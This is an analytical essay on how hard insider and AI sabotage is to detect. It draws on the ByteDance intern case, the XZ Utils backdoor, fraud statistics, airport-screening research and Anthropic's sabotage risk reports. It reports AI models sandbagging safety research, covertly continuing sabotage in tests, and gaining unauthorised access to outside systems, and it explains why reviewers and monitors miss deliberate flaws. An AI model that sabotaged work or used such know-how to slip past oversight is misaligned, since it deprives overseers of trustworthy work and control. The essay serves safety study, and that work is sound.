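Nobody has published a reliable figure for the damage. Fortune (2024) reported claims on social media of up to $10 million. ByteDance called the rumoured losses greatly exaggerated, according to 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). The company said the interference had affected a research project but not its official projects or other business, TechNode (2024) reported. It still sued Tian for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages, plus expenses and a public apology.

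A court in Beijing rejected ByteDance's claim for damages and its request for an apology. It ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan (roughly $70,000) for breach of contract and to forfeit his wages. Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals three years of intern pay plus the company's legal costs. If so, the award is a poor measure of how much damage he did. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026.

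The largest loss may have been the engineers' time and the experiments they could not run while they looked for the fault. Both are hard to value in money.

Open destruction tends to be discovered much sooner. In September 2024, an engineer at a different company entered a command to delete another department's AI files and went home. IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) reports that the command ran for more than 17 hours before operations staff traced and stopped it. That is far shorter than even the two months in ByteDance's notice. The command affected about 89 terabytes of data and halted the department's projects. The engineer was sentenced to five years and ten months in prison and lost an appeal in June 2026.

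### The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is free file-compression software included in most versions of Linux. For years a single volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending in small, useful changes. In *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, Russ Cox (2024) used public records to reconstruct what followed.

In the spring of 2022, people with no history in the project complained that Collin was too slow and should bring in another maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and reminded them that XZ was an unpaid hobby. He also mentioned that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. Many people who have studied the case think the attacker invented the complainers, though nobody has proved it.

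Jia Tan could change the code directly by the end of 2022 and first published a release in March 2023. The first release with the backdoor followed in February 2024, more than two years after Jia Tan's first contribution. The backdoor would have let its owner run commands on affected servers. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, discovered the backdoor while measuring the performance of something else. He noticed that remote logins to his test machine used too much processing power and took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He also remembered odd errors from automated tests a few weeks earlier. He traced the problem to XZ and published a warning on 29 March 2024, about five weeks after the first bad release. Some development versions of Linux already included the backdoor, but the main stable versions did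 not.

Freund was not reviewing XZ and had no reason to suspect its maintainer. He found the backdoor because it caused a half-second delay and he was the kind of engineer who investigates a delay that small. Some sabotage has no such side effect. For example, an analysis of a safety filter would run just as fast if someone swapped the two groups it compares.

Other people had seen the odd test errors too. Richard Jones, an engineer at Red Hat, wrote afterwards that his team had worked with Jia Tan to fix them, believing they were an ordinary bug. The ByteDance engineers similarly discussed their failed runs with Tian in the room. It is natural to ask the person who knows the code best, and companies now routinely ask AI agents to explain and repair their own errors. An agent that caused an error deliberately could use its explanation to hide that.

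### How long insider fraud lasts

Two famous cases can't show what is typical. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) regularly asks its members about frauds that people committed against their own employers. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. The median time before detection was 12 months, and the median loss was $104,000.

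Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common route. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, and customers and suppliers about a third. Only about one fraud in twenty was discovered by accident, as the two software cases were. Fraud usually leaves money or goods missing, and someone is often keeping track of those, but a company may not know that it has lost research progress.

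The median loss was $40,000 for frauds that lasted six months or less and $1,115,000 for those that lasted more than five years. Frauds found by surveillance or monitoring had lasted a median of 6 months, compared with 24 months for those the employer learned about from the police. ACFE concludes that active methods can find fraud up to four times faster, though some of that difference may arise because monitoring catches the frauds that are easiest to find.

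Trust seems to make fraud more expensive. Fraudsters who had worked for their employer for more than ten years caused a median loss of $200,000, compared with $50,000 for those in their first year. But long-serving staff also tend to be more senior and have access to more money, so trust is only part of the explanation.

### Sabotage of computer systems

*Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005), a joint project of Carnegie Mellon University's CERT programme and the US Secret Service, examined 49 attacks by insiders on computer systems. Most of the attackers were former employees with a grievance, and most acted after something had gone wrong at work, such as a dismissal. Almost all had received administrator or other privileged access when hired. In most cases the organisation noticed only when a system behaved strangely or stopped working.

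Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak (2008), in *The “Big Picture” of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures*, looked for patterns in 30 sabotage cases. The typical saboteur was disgruntled because the job had not met their expectations, and a stressful event such as a reprimand often made this worse. Colleagues or managers could often see worrying behaviour before the sabotage, but the organisation did nothing about it.

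CERT's *Insider IT Sabotage* describes one case in which a former system administrator permanently destroyed 18 months of cancer research and another in which a company lost $10 million.

These saboteurs are a poor model for a misaligned AI that does its job slightly badly. Most had already left their jobs, wanted revenge, and broke things in ways their victims were bound to notice. Tian's case is closer because he was still a trusted member of the team.

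### The cases that nobody found

Both sets of figures include only insiders who were caught. Suppose 100 employees start defrauding their companies, and investigators catch 30 of them in the first year, catch 30 later, and never catch the other 40. A survey of investigators would report a median duration of 12 months, although only 30% of the frauds were discovered in that time. The reported median would still be 12 months if 4,000 employees were never caught instead of 40.

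ACFE also asked each member to describe only the largest fraud they had investigated in a period of less than two years. The investigation had to be complete, and the member had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. Including only the largest frauds probably makes the typical loss too high. It may also make the typical duration too long for detected frauds as a whole, because large frauds tend to last longer. Leaving out undetected frauds has the opposite effect, and there is no good way to tell which effect is larger.

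The bias is probably worse for sabotage than for theft. A company that discovers a theft can usually tell that someone stole from it, but it can repair sabotaged work and record the problem as a bug. CERT could only study cases that somebody had recognised as attacks, and destroyed servers are much easier to recognise as an attack than slightly worse research. The typical case in its records may therefore be much more obvious than the typical act of sabotage.

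Like the counts of flawed Linux changes, these figures don't give a detection rate. They are more useful as a warning about how long fraud can last. Even among the frauds that investigators solved, half had gone on for a year or more.

### Why people miss the warning signs

According to ACFE, 84% of the perpetrators had shown at least one behavioural warning sign. The most common were living beyond their means (39%) and financial difficulties (29%). But the investigators reported these signs after they knew who was guilty, and ACFE gives no comparable figure for honest employees, so the 84% figure doesn't show that employers could catch most fraudsters by watching for such signs.

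Suppose 10 of a company's 10,000 employees are committing fraud, and 84% of the fraudsters show a warning sign. If 20% of honest employees also show one, because they are getting divorced or have money troubles, about 8 fraudsters and 1,998 honest employees will show a sign. Only about one in 240 of these people is guilty, so a manager who ignores a single sign is usually right to do so.

But organisations also ignore much stronger signs. Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014) draws ten lessons from cases at high-security organisations, including not to assume that people will read red flags properly. One example is Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009. Colleagues had heard Hasan defend violent extremism, yet supervisors wrote him favourable evaluations and the Army promoted him. The FBI had seen his emails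 to an extremist preacher and decided they were consistent with his research.

Ordinary incentives explain much of this. The Army was short of psychiatrists, and a supervisor who writes a damning evaluation has to defend it and may lose a member of staff. The evidence was also spread among different people, and each piece had an innocent explanation. Bunn and Sagan warn against believing that serious insider threats happen only in other organisations. That belief makes innocent explanations even more attractive.

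Something similar may have happened at ByteDance. Tian says that another intern had been shutting down people's programs, and that team members complained to their manager without result. ByteDance attributed the attacks to Tian's unhappiness with how the team shared computing resources. In both accounts, a dispute over computing power came before the sabotage, which fits the pattern in the CERT research.

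A company that depends on an AI agent has incentives like the Army's. If engineers report that the agent keeps making oddly harmful mistakes, calling the mistakes bugs is much easier than taking the reports seriously, which might mean withdrawing a system that does a large share of the company's work.

### Many copies of one model

The first big difference between a human insider and an AI model is that a company may have thousands of identical copies of the model at work. If they all have the same misaligned aim, every attempt at sabotage is another chance to discover it. Say that reviewers catch 30% of sabotaged analyses and recognise a tenth of those as deliberate. Each attempt then has a 3% chance of exposing the model, and the chance that at least one of n attempts exposes it is

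1 − 0.97ⁿ.

That comes to 26% for 10 attempts and 95% for 100. Dismissing Tian removed one saboteur, but a company that identifies a misaligned model can withdraw every copy.

This should make a model that sabotages often much easier to catch than a person, but it helps far less against a model that makes only a few attempts. The formula also overestimates the chance of detection, because reviewers who miss one error will tend to miss others like it. Detection also requires somebody to compare incidents across teams. The March fault at ByteDance and the later failures affected different projects, and apparently nobody connected them until afterwards.

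Tips from colleagues expose more fraud than any other route, and copies of an AI model could also make those tips rarer. As agents take over more of a team's work, fewer people are close enough to notice something odd, and a copy that shares the saboteur's aim has no reason to report it. In ACFE's data, frauds by three or more people caused a median loss of $324,000, compared with $55,000 for one person, and took just as long to detect. Human conspirators have to recruit one another and risk a refusal, a step that copies of a model would not need if they were all inclined to act the same way.

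### Logs and repeated tests

A company can record nearly everything an AI agent does, including each command and file change. These records make sabotage easier to detect, though mostly after somebody has become suspicious. The login records at ByteDance were useful only after a colleague found the altered code.

Logs are less helpful for establishing intent. Tian's login was incriminating because he had no obvious reason to be on that machine. If an AI agent is assigned an analysis and writes a flawed one, the logs would only confirm that it made the error. Recognising an error in assigned work as deliberate may be harder with an AI than it was in either software case. If an agent goes outside its task, for instance by changing another team's files, the logs should be as useful as they were against Tian.

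Repeated testing is a clearer advantage, because a company can put a model through the same working day 300 times, which no employer can do with an employee. If the model sabotages 1% of tasks of a certain kind, 300 runs have a 95% chance of including at least one attempt (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The testers can also choose tasks with known answers, so they are more likely to notice the attempt than a reviewer who comes across it in ordinary work.

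Testing a model works only if it behaves in the test as it does elsewhere. Employers have the same problem with employees, who behave well during an inspection, but a company can vary a model's tests as often as it likes. Researchers can also train a model to sabotage its work and see whether auditors catch it, which would be unethical to do with a person.

### Motives, trust and the amount of work

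A model has no debts, divorce or expensive new car, so most of the warning signs on ACFE's list don't apply to it. Managers can watch a disgruntled administrator more closely after a dismissal or a missed promotion, but a model needs no such trigger. Both differences make its sabotage harder to detect. Losing the warning signs matters less than the 84% figure suggests, because most people who show them are innocent, and a model's written reasoning may partly replace them. Without a grudge, a model may also be less likely to attempt sabotage, but that doesn't make an attempt easier to catch.

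Human saboteurs also have to earn their access. Jia Tan needed more than a year of useful contributions to gain control of XZ, and the attack could have failed at any point if Collin had found another helper. An AI agent may get permission to change important code on its first day, because the company trusts its developer or has used an earlier version of the agent. That leaves people less time to notice a problem before the agent can do harm.

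Fatigue also limits how much a human saboteur can do, and colleagues may notice that he looks overworked. Tian's former colleagues later wondered how he had found time to interfere with their work, keep up with their troubleshooting and run a large project of his own. An AI agent can work on several tasks at once without looking overworked.

Because an AI produces so much work, each piece is also less likely to be reviewed carefully. If reviewers can examine 50 analyses a week and the staff produce 100, they can cover half of them. If AI agents produce 2,000, the same reviewers can cover 2.5%. They can prioritize the most important analyses and screen the rest with software, but they cannot investigate every strange result. ByteDance had engineers in three cities working around the clock on the failures of a single project, and they still needed luck to find the cause.

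## Airport screeners looking for rare weapons

A reviewer checking for sabotage is looking for something that may never turn up. Airport screeners have a similar task, because hardly any of the bags they X-ray contain a gun or a bomb. When targets are rare, people miss a larger share of them, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

### How much rarity matters

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner described the effect in *Nature* in 2005. Their volunteers looked for tools among overlapping objects in images that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed about 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and about 30% when 1% of the images did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* also gives the lower frequency of tools as 1%, but Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, gives it as 2%.

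In 2013, Wolfe and colleagues reported on 125 newly trained US airport screeners who searched simulated bags as part of their final evaluation. Even with their training, the screeners were worse at finding weapons when at most 5% of the bags contained one than when half did.

For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening workload over nine months, with the radiologists' consent. Six radiologists later read all 100 again in a separate session. Researchers at Duke University analysed more than 20 million bag searches from a smartphone game (Medical Xpress, 2013). At Carnegie Mellon University, people watched simulated security cameras for two hours.

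| Who searched | Missed when targets were common | Missed when targets were rare |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers, simulated luggage | about 7% (in half the images) | about 30% (in 1%) |
| Radiologists, mammograms | under 15% (in half the cases) | about 30% (normal workload) |
| Game players, simulated luggage | 8% (items that appeared over 1% of the time) | 73% (under 0.15%) |
| Camera watchers | 25% (25 threats in two hours) | 45% (2 threats) |

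The radiologists' result is the most convincing because they read the same mammograms both times, so the rare cancers can't have been harder to see. Some of the difference may still have come from the setting, since people might concentrate harder in a special session than during routine work.

Half the bags in the game held a forbidden item, so players had no reason to get used to finding nothing. They still missed the particular items that rarely came up. This matters for AI review because it suggests that people can be alert in general yet poor at spotting one unusual kind of target.

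### Why people miss what they rarely see

A screener can miss a gun by ending the search before looking at it, or by looking at it and deciding that it is probably harmless. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, argued that rarity causes both errors because it leads people to stop searching sooner and to require more evidence before reporting a weapon.

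Psychologists distinguish how readily people say yes from how well they can tell targets from other things. They measure the second with

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations. Suppose a screener catches 93% of weapons and wrongly flags 5% of harmless bags. That gives a d′ of about 3.1. If the screener then starts to demand more evidence, the detection rate might fall to 70% and the false-alarm rate to 0.5%. The d′ is still about 3.1, so the screener can tell guns from hairdryers as well as before but says yes less often.

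Wolfe and Van Wert tested a simpler explanation, that people get into the habit of answering "no" and answer too fast, by putting a target in 98% of the images. Habit alone should have made people say "yes" faster. It didn't, but they made more false alarms, as expected if they had lowered their standard of evidence. In a second experiment, prevalence varied, and people's readiness to say "yes" rose and fell with it. So did the time they searched before saying "no", while d′, a measure of how well they could distinguish targets from non-targets, stayed the same. A change in the standard of evidence alone would not explain why they also stopped searching sooner when targets were rarer.

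In one eye-tracking experiment in Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, students looked for rare letters among 24 shapes. In the ordinary version of the task, they missed 32% of the letters. They never looked at about 18% of the letters, and they looked at another 14% without recognising them. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in the title of their paper, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. If they are right, a reviewer may need more interesting work or more breaks as much as a different standard of evidence.

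Demanding more evidence for rare things isn't irrational in itself. To keep the total cost of errors as low as possible, a screener should say yes when the image is at least this many times as likely with a weapon as without one:

(1 − p) / p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

If 1% of bags contain a weapon and both errors are equally bad, a screener should open a bag only when its image is at least 99 times as likely with a weapon inside as without one. If missing a weapon is 1,000 times as bad as opening a harmless bag, that figure falls to about 0.1, and the screener should open the bag even when it is probably harmless. The searchers in these experiments may have kept their total errors low, which is the wrong aim when one miss could be a disaster.

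### Bursts of frequent targets

The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies in 2007, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped was giving people short bursts of searches in which targets were common and they were told whether they were right. The bursts also increased false alarms. The newly trained screeners also did better after such a burst when weapons were rare.

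In the invented example above, suppose a burst returns the screener to the old standard of evidence. Among 10,000 bags, 100 of which contain a weapon, the screener catches 23 more weapons and stops about 450 more harmless bags, or nearly 20 for each extra weapon. That is probably worthwhile at an airport, where a search takes a few minutes. It would be harder to justify to a research team if each false alarm took up half a day of somebody's time.

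Another remedy eliminated the effect. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which people had to choose the item that most resembled the target, and they often chose the target itself. But this method also flags an item in every harmless bag. When other researchers added a second question, asking whether the chosen item really was a target, the effect came back.

Becker and colleagues tried scattering the extra targets through the work. In their first experiment, 102 students searched 250 displays, of which 10% contained the letter T. Some students also searched 50 test displays, mixed in at random, that all contained a T and were followed by feedback. The tests improved detection on the other displays about as much as a single burst did. False alarms stayed around 1 or 2%, but the task was very easy, so the method might still cause false alarms in harder work.

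The next experiment had two targets, T and O. Students whose tests all contained one letter got better at finding that letter but not the other. The tests helped even without feedback, though people who received it did better overall. The tests seem to work mainly by making people expect a particular target and look for things like it.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* was less favourable to inserted tests, finding that they did no better than having two people screen each case. That is a demanding standard, since a second reader doubles the work. But the experiments that Becker and colleagues cite had mixed results on whether a second reader helps with rare targets.

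### Fictional weapons in real bags

Many airports already test screeners while they work. Their threat image projection systems insert a stored X-ray image of a weapon into the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, they immediately see a message that the weapon was fictional. The system also records how many of these weapons each screener finds. Under EU rules, a screener who falls below a minimum has to retrain and pass a test before going back to work.

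There is some evidence that this improves detection. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system, compared with those that had not, and screeners said it made the job more engaging. But airports that adopt it may also differ in other ways that affect detection, and the claim is hard to check because US performance data are secret.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that screeners at one European airport detected 88% of the fictional weapons, and that detection rates in earlier studies were about 80 to 90%. They also had 51 professional screeners rate 600 of the images. The screeners found about a third unrealistic, either because the weapon was oddly positioned among the other objects or because it was in a place where no terrorist would put it.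 They found 65% of the images unrealistic when the system had put the weapon among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it was in a bag.

The 88% is therefore probably too high for real weapons, as the researchers say. Live Science's *Mental Bias Puts Airport Security at Risk, and This Tech Could Help* reports that airport security failed to stop 95% of the dangerous items in a covert 2015 test by the US Department of Homeland Security. The two figures come from different countries, and a checkpoint can fail for reasons unrelated to reading X-rays. Still, an airport would be taking a risk by relying on its 88%.

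Unrealistic tests are still useful for comparing screeners, since those who find more fictional weapons also do better on a separate certification test.

### What practice on honest errors does

AI agents make plenty of honest mistakes, so someone who reviews their work gets far more practice at finding errors than an airport screener gets at finding weapons. The prevalence effect should be mild for a deliberate flaw that looks like one of these mistakes, because the effect depends on how common all similar errors are, and the reviewer sees such errors every week. Practice helps much less if the deliberate flaw is of an unfamiliar kind, just as the students who had practised finding a T were no better at finding an O.

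Practice also becomes scarcer as models improve. If half of 1,000 analyses are flawed and reviewers miss 7% of the flaws, 35 get through. If only ten are flawed and reviewers miss 30%, three get through. The company is much better off as far as honest errors go. But a misaligned model's deliberate flaws need not become rarer as its honest work gets better, and each would now be about four times as likely to get through. (The two miss rates come from the volunteers who searched simulated luggage, so the example only shows the direction.)

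Reviewers who catch a flaw must still judge whether it was deliberate, and deliberate flaws are much rarer than honest mistakes. Suppose reviewers fix 1,000 flaws, one of which was sabotage. By the formula above, if a false accusation and a missed sabotage are equally bad, a reviewer should call a flaw sabotage only if the evidence is at least 999 times as likely under sabotage as under an honest mistake. As the Linux cases suggest, the code alone rarely provides such evidence. Practice may even make reviewers worse at recognising sabotage, because each bug with an innocent explanation gives them reason to expect the next one to be innocent too. Regular practice will therefore probably raise the detection rate but do little to raise the attribution rate.

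When targets are rare, people can also widen their idea of what counts as a target, rather than miss more of them. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) contrasts these two effects and examines whether feedback determines which one occurs. Reviewers who rarely see a serious flaw might start objecting to trivial ones.

### Recent evidence from AI work

Two recent sources cover people checking AI output, though neither varied how common the errors were. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,503 Americans. Many said they check AI output, for example against other sources online, but such answers are weak evidence of what people do. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewed patient messages drafted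 by AI and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) tested people who label images for AI systems and varied how often the images contained a target. People missed a larger share of targets when targets were rarer, and in one experiment they missed over half when 10% of images contained one. Combining several people's answers made this worse. If seven people each have a 55% chance of missing a target and err independently, a majority of them will miss it 61% of the time. All seven will miss it less than 2% of the time, so letting a single objection trigger a closer look would catch more targets, but it would also cause more false alarms.

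AI reviewers may also check less when they expect few errors. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed financial statements drafted by AI. It was told how common errors were, that each check took 3 minutes, and that each missed error would lose 10 hours. Checking all nine lines took 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% (27/600) of the statements had an error. When the stated rate was 2%, the model checked nothing in three out of four cases.

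That decision was nearly right. A single check found about a third of the errors, so at a 2% error rate it took 3 minutes and saved roughly 4. But an error rate based on an agent's honest mistakes would be too low if the agent also sabotaged its work.

### Planting flaws in reviewers' work

A company could copy the airports by adding analyses with known flaws to its reviewers' ordinary work. This would show how many flaws they catch when they aren't expecting a test and might keep them looking. The results with T and O suggest that the company should vary the flaws widely and include some of the kinds it fears most, even if honest agents rarely make them.

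Measuring one reviewer's detection rate takes a long time. If a reviewer catches 6 of 10 planted flaws, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 30% to 85%. An airport screener can check ten bags in a few minutes, but the contractors who reviewed short programs for OpenAI spent about 50 minutes on each, so even ten tests would fill a working day. Most companies would do better to pool their reviewers' results and measure the whole team.

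Tests can also lead reviewers to dismiss real sabotage, because a reviewer who finds something alarming may assume that the company planted it. The immediate message in threat image projection avoids this problem, because if a screener reports a gun and no message appears, the gun is real. A company that told reviewers about its tests only at the end of the month would lose that advantage, and would also have to keep anyone from using the flawed analyses in the meantime.

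## How Anthropic has assessed its own models' sabotage risk

An AI developer that worries about sabotage by its own models has to look for something it may never have seen, in far more work than its staff can read. Anthropic explains its reasoning about this risk most fully in its Risk Reports of February and August 2026.

The February report focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model and the one its staff used most. Anthropic rated the risk from sabotage "very low but not negligible". The August report covers the period up to 15 July and focuses on two stronger models, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2. Anthropic rated the risk "low" this time. Both ratings cover only catastrophes, so they exclude harms such as a spoiled sales forecast, even an expensive one.

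### Eight routes to harm

Anthropic lists eight routes by which a misaligned model could make a later catastrophe more likely. The table gives its February assessment of each route. The last two columns show how much of Anthropic's confidence came from the model being unlikely to attempt the route, and how much from monitoring and similar safeguards.

| Route | Acts needed | Confidence from low propensity | Confidence from monitoring |
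|---|---|---|---|
| Widespread sandbagging on safety research | Many, simple | Strong | Weak |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Few, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Weaknesses in code that help later models | Few, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Corrupting later models' training data | Some, fairly complex | Strong | Moderate |
| Copying itself out of the company | Few, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
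| Running without permission inside the company | Some, complex | Moderate | Weak |
| Sabotaging research at other AI developers | Varied | Moderate | Moderate |
| Distorting advice to major governments | Many, fairly complex | Strong | Weak |

The two routes that concern safety research at Anthropic and the one that concerns governments depend heavily on deference, because someone has to accept poor work or a slanted briefing without checking it. On several of the other routes, the model would also face security measures that work whether or not anyone trusts the model.

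Anthropic's confidence about the risks of widespread sandbagging and sabotaged advice to governments comes mainly from its belief that the model is unlikely to attempt either. The protections that would remain if that belief were wrong are weaker, and monitoring is among the weakest.

### Sandbagging across many safety projects

In February, Anthropic thought selective sandbagging was unlikely to more than quadruple the time it needed to carry out a specific experiment or build a specific safeguard. It published no calculation for this figure, but reasoned that people frequently took part in and reviewed every critical part of its safety research, so Claude did not commonly do any of those parts alone.

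A factor of four is a lot even if the estimate is right. If sandbagging quadrupled the time for one project in five, and all the projects were the same size, the whole programme would take

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6

times as long. A two-year plan would take more than three years.

The figure could also go out of date quickly, because the more useful an honest agent is, the more sandbagging can slow the work. Suppose an experiment takes a researcher 40 hours alone and 10 hours with an honest agent. A researcher who promptly gives up on a sandbagging agent can do the work alone, so sandbagging slows the experiment by at most a factor of four. If a better agent cuts the honest time to 2 hours, the maximum slowdown rises to a factor of 20. This is one way to interpret the figure, and Anthropic may have had another in mind.

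Time is also an incomplete measure. Anthropic's description of sandbagging includes false answers to questions people would normally trust the model to answer, such as what is causing a bug. If a researcher accepts a false answer, the experiment may finish on schedule but produce a wrong result.

The estimate depends most on human participation, which may be a weaker safeguard than Anthropic assumed. ByteDance's engineers were about as involved as people can be, and they still treated the sabotage as a technical fault for weeks.

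Human participation is probably also declining. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that by August Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebases. An AI model also reviews proposed changes to that code, and Mowshowitz infers from this that people no longer do most of the reviews. On an internal test using problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved, Model 2 found the root cause 62.8% of the time, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85%.

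Production code differs from safety research, so none of this shows that the February premise has failed. But Anthropic expected the premise to weaken, and said that its whole assessment would be in doubt if the model did nearly all the important work in a critical safety or security function and no expert routinely reviewed that work closely enough to spot serious problems. Anthropic would have to publish how much time its experts spend on such reviews, and what they find, for outsiders to judge how close it is to that point.

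Anthropic had two other ways to notice sandbagging, but it had limited confidence in both. It thought a model that sandbagged regularly would be fairly likely to mention this in its written reasoning, except in cases so simple that the model hardly needed to reason. It could also compare a model's performance in safety research with its performance elsewhere, but research areas differ so much in difficulty that Anthropic was not confident this would reveal sandbagging.

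### A few targeted acts

A model that reversed the result of one important experiment, as in the safety-filter example, would need far fewer acts of sabotage. Anthropic considered this harder because the model would have to recognise an opportunity that mattered and where it was unlikely to be caught. The company also says it tries not to rely too much on any one result, and tests findings in more ways as it relies on them more. If its staff do this, the practice corrects one of the worst effects of deference, that people check important work no more carefully than routine work.

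Anthropic's most optimistic claim about this route is that catching even a low percentage of the attempts would probably prevent a catastrophe, because catching one would lead the company to look for the others and undo most of the damage.

This works only if the model makes other attempts, but Anthropic describes the route as needing few acts. If reviewers catch 20% of attempts and the model makes only one, it has an 80% chance of succeeding.

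Somebody also has to recognise the act as sabotage. Anthropic's claim is about acts that would be "fairly clearly misaligned if observed directly", and it is reasonable for those. But a reviewer would probably take a flaw in the model's assigned work for a mistake, as happened with some of the deliberately flawed Linux changes, and after fixing it would have no reason to look for others.

Anthropic would then have to act in time, since it says it could reverse most of the harm if it caught the sabotage "reasonably quickly". By most accounts ByteDance took months to catch its sabotage, and half the frauds in ACFE's survey lasted a year or more. In that time Anthropic might train its next model based on a wrong safety result. It could retrain the model at great expense, but only if it realised it needed to.

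Anthropic adds that its monitoring works less well on suggesting hypotheses and interpreting results. Reviewers also have the least to check in those parts of research. The safety researchers who scored AI-written proposals agreed with one another only about half the time.

### Advice to governments

Anthropic believes government use accounts for a large majority of the sabotage risk that remains outside the leading AI developers. It is concerned that a model could shape the information and ideas that reach important decision-makers. In February, it thought this would require the model to make many small choices, across many conversations, about what to show officials and their advisers, without the pattern becoming obvious.

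The experiment on eight weeks of covert persuasion somewhat supports this. But an official who asks a model for an estimate, like the manager who asks for a market analysis, may have no prior view to defend. If a decision depends on a single number, a model might need only one well-timed error rather than a campaign of persuasion.

Anthropic was somewhat reassured that governments adopt new technology cautiously and that AI models did not have a public reputation for being highly reliable. The second point is less reassuring than it sounds, because the students in the flight simulator underestimated their automated aid and still made errors by following it.

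The company also has little ability to monitor what its models do inside a government. It reasonably expected officials to notice clumsy or inexplicable recommendations, but they might not notice a plausible one based on a wrong figure. Anthropic said it would reconsider its assessment if there were credible evidence that a major government, in a setting where Claude was in use, was relying on any language model heavily enough for the model to influence high-stakes decisions. Such evidence could easily arrive late, because governments don't usually publish how they prepare their decisions.

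### How often models attempt sabotage

The February assessment relies heavily on claims about propensity for sabotage, so the evidence for those claims deserves a close look. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, conducted the study of four frontier models that found no confirmed sabotage of safety research.

The institute's results for Claude Mythos Preview, a later and stronger model, were less reassuring. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the model did not sabotage research tasks that it started from scratch. But when testers gave it tasks in which earlier steps had already moved towards sabotage, it continued the sabotage at twice the rate of its predecessors, and in most of those cases it did so covertly.

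A doubled rate can still be low, and the testers had to supply the first steps themselves. But the set-up is plausible, because agents often pick up unfinished work from other copies of the same model. These results suggest that a company can't count on a copy that finds sabotage in progress to stop and report it.

Anthropic also found covert interference by some models in the summer of 2026. Together, these results show that some models will engage in sabotage in at least some situations. They don't show how often this happens in ordinary work, because testers look for situations in which a model might misbehave, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test.

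METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly on that last point when it reviewed the company's separate sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, which was nearly identical to the sabotage part of the February Risk Report. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. But it doubted that Anthropic's alignment assessment, the set of tests meant to reveal dangerous aims, was sensitive enough. The assessment had missed some minor misaligned behaviour, and METR suspected there was more. METR also said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

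### An audit of three known saboteurs

Researchers can test whether an assessment would catch a saboteur by giving auditors a model trained to be one. In one exercise with five models, they had trained three as saboteurs. A human auditor working with an automated one identified all three, while the automated auditor alone found only one.

The three saboteurs were overt, meaning that nobody had trained them to hide what they were doing from an audit. A model that concealed its aims would probably be harder to identify. Identifying all three is also statistically compatible with a true success rate of only about 30%, and two innocent models are too few to show how often the auditors would accuse an innocent one.

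When Anthropic's testers approved commands in Claude Code, adding a person to the automatic check stopped almost nothing extra. In the audit, adding a person raised the number of saboteurs caught from one to all three. This may be mostly because an auditor has time and is looking for trouble, whereas someone clicking through permission prompts wants to get on with the task. On this small sample, a company that replaced its human auditors with the automated one to save money would have missed two of the three saboteurs.

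### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic kept its rating at "very low" until the summer of 2026. On 25 June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its report on Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, changing its description of the alignment risk from "low" to "very low". Seven weeks later, the August Risk Report raised the rating to "low".

Anthropic explained that the change reflected greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. It did not claim to have found a saboteur, and it maintained that its arguments probably still supported "very low". Mowshowitz calls "very low" misleading at best and leans towards "medium". He also points out that nobody has strictly defined these words, which makes the dispute hard to settle. If "very low" had meant less than one chance in 10,000 a year, for example, Anthropic and its critics could have argued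 about whether the evidence supported that.

### Incidents that went unnoticed

On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth. All four happened during hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet.

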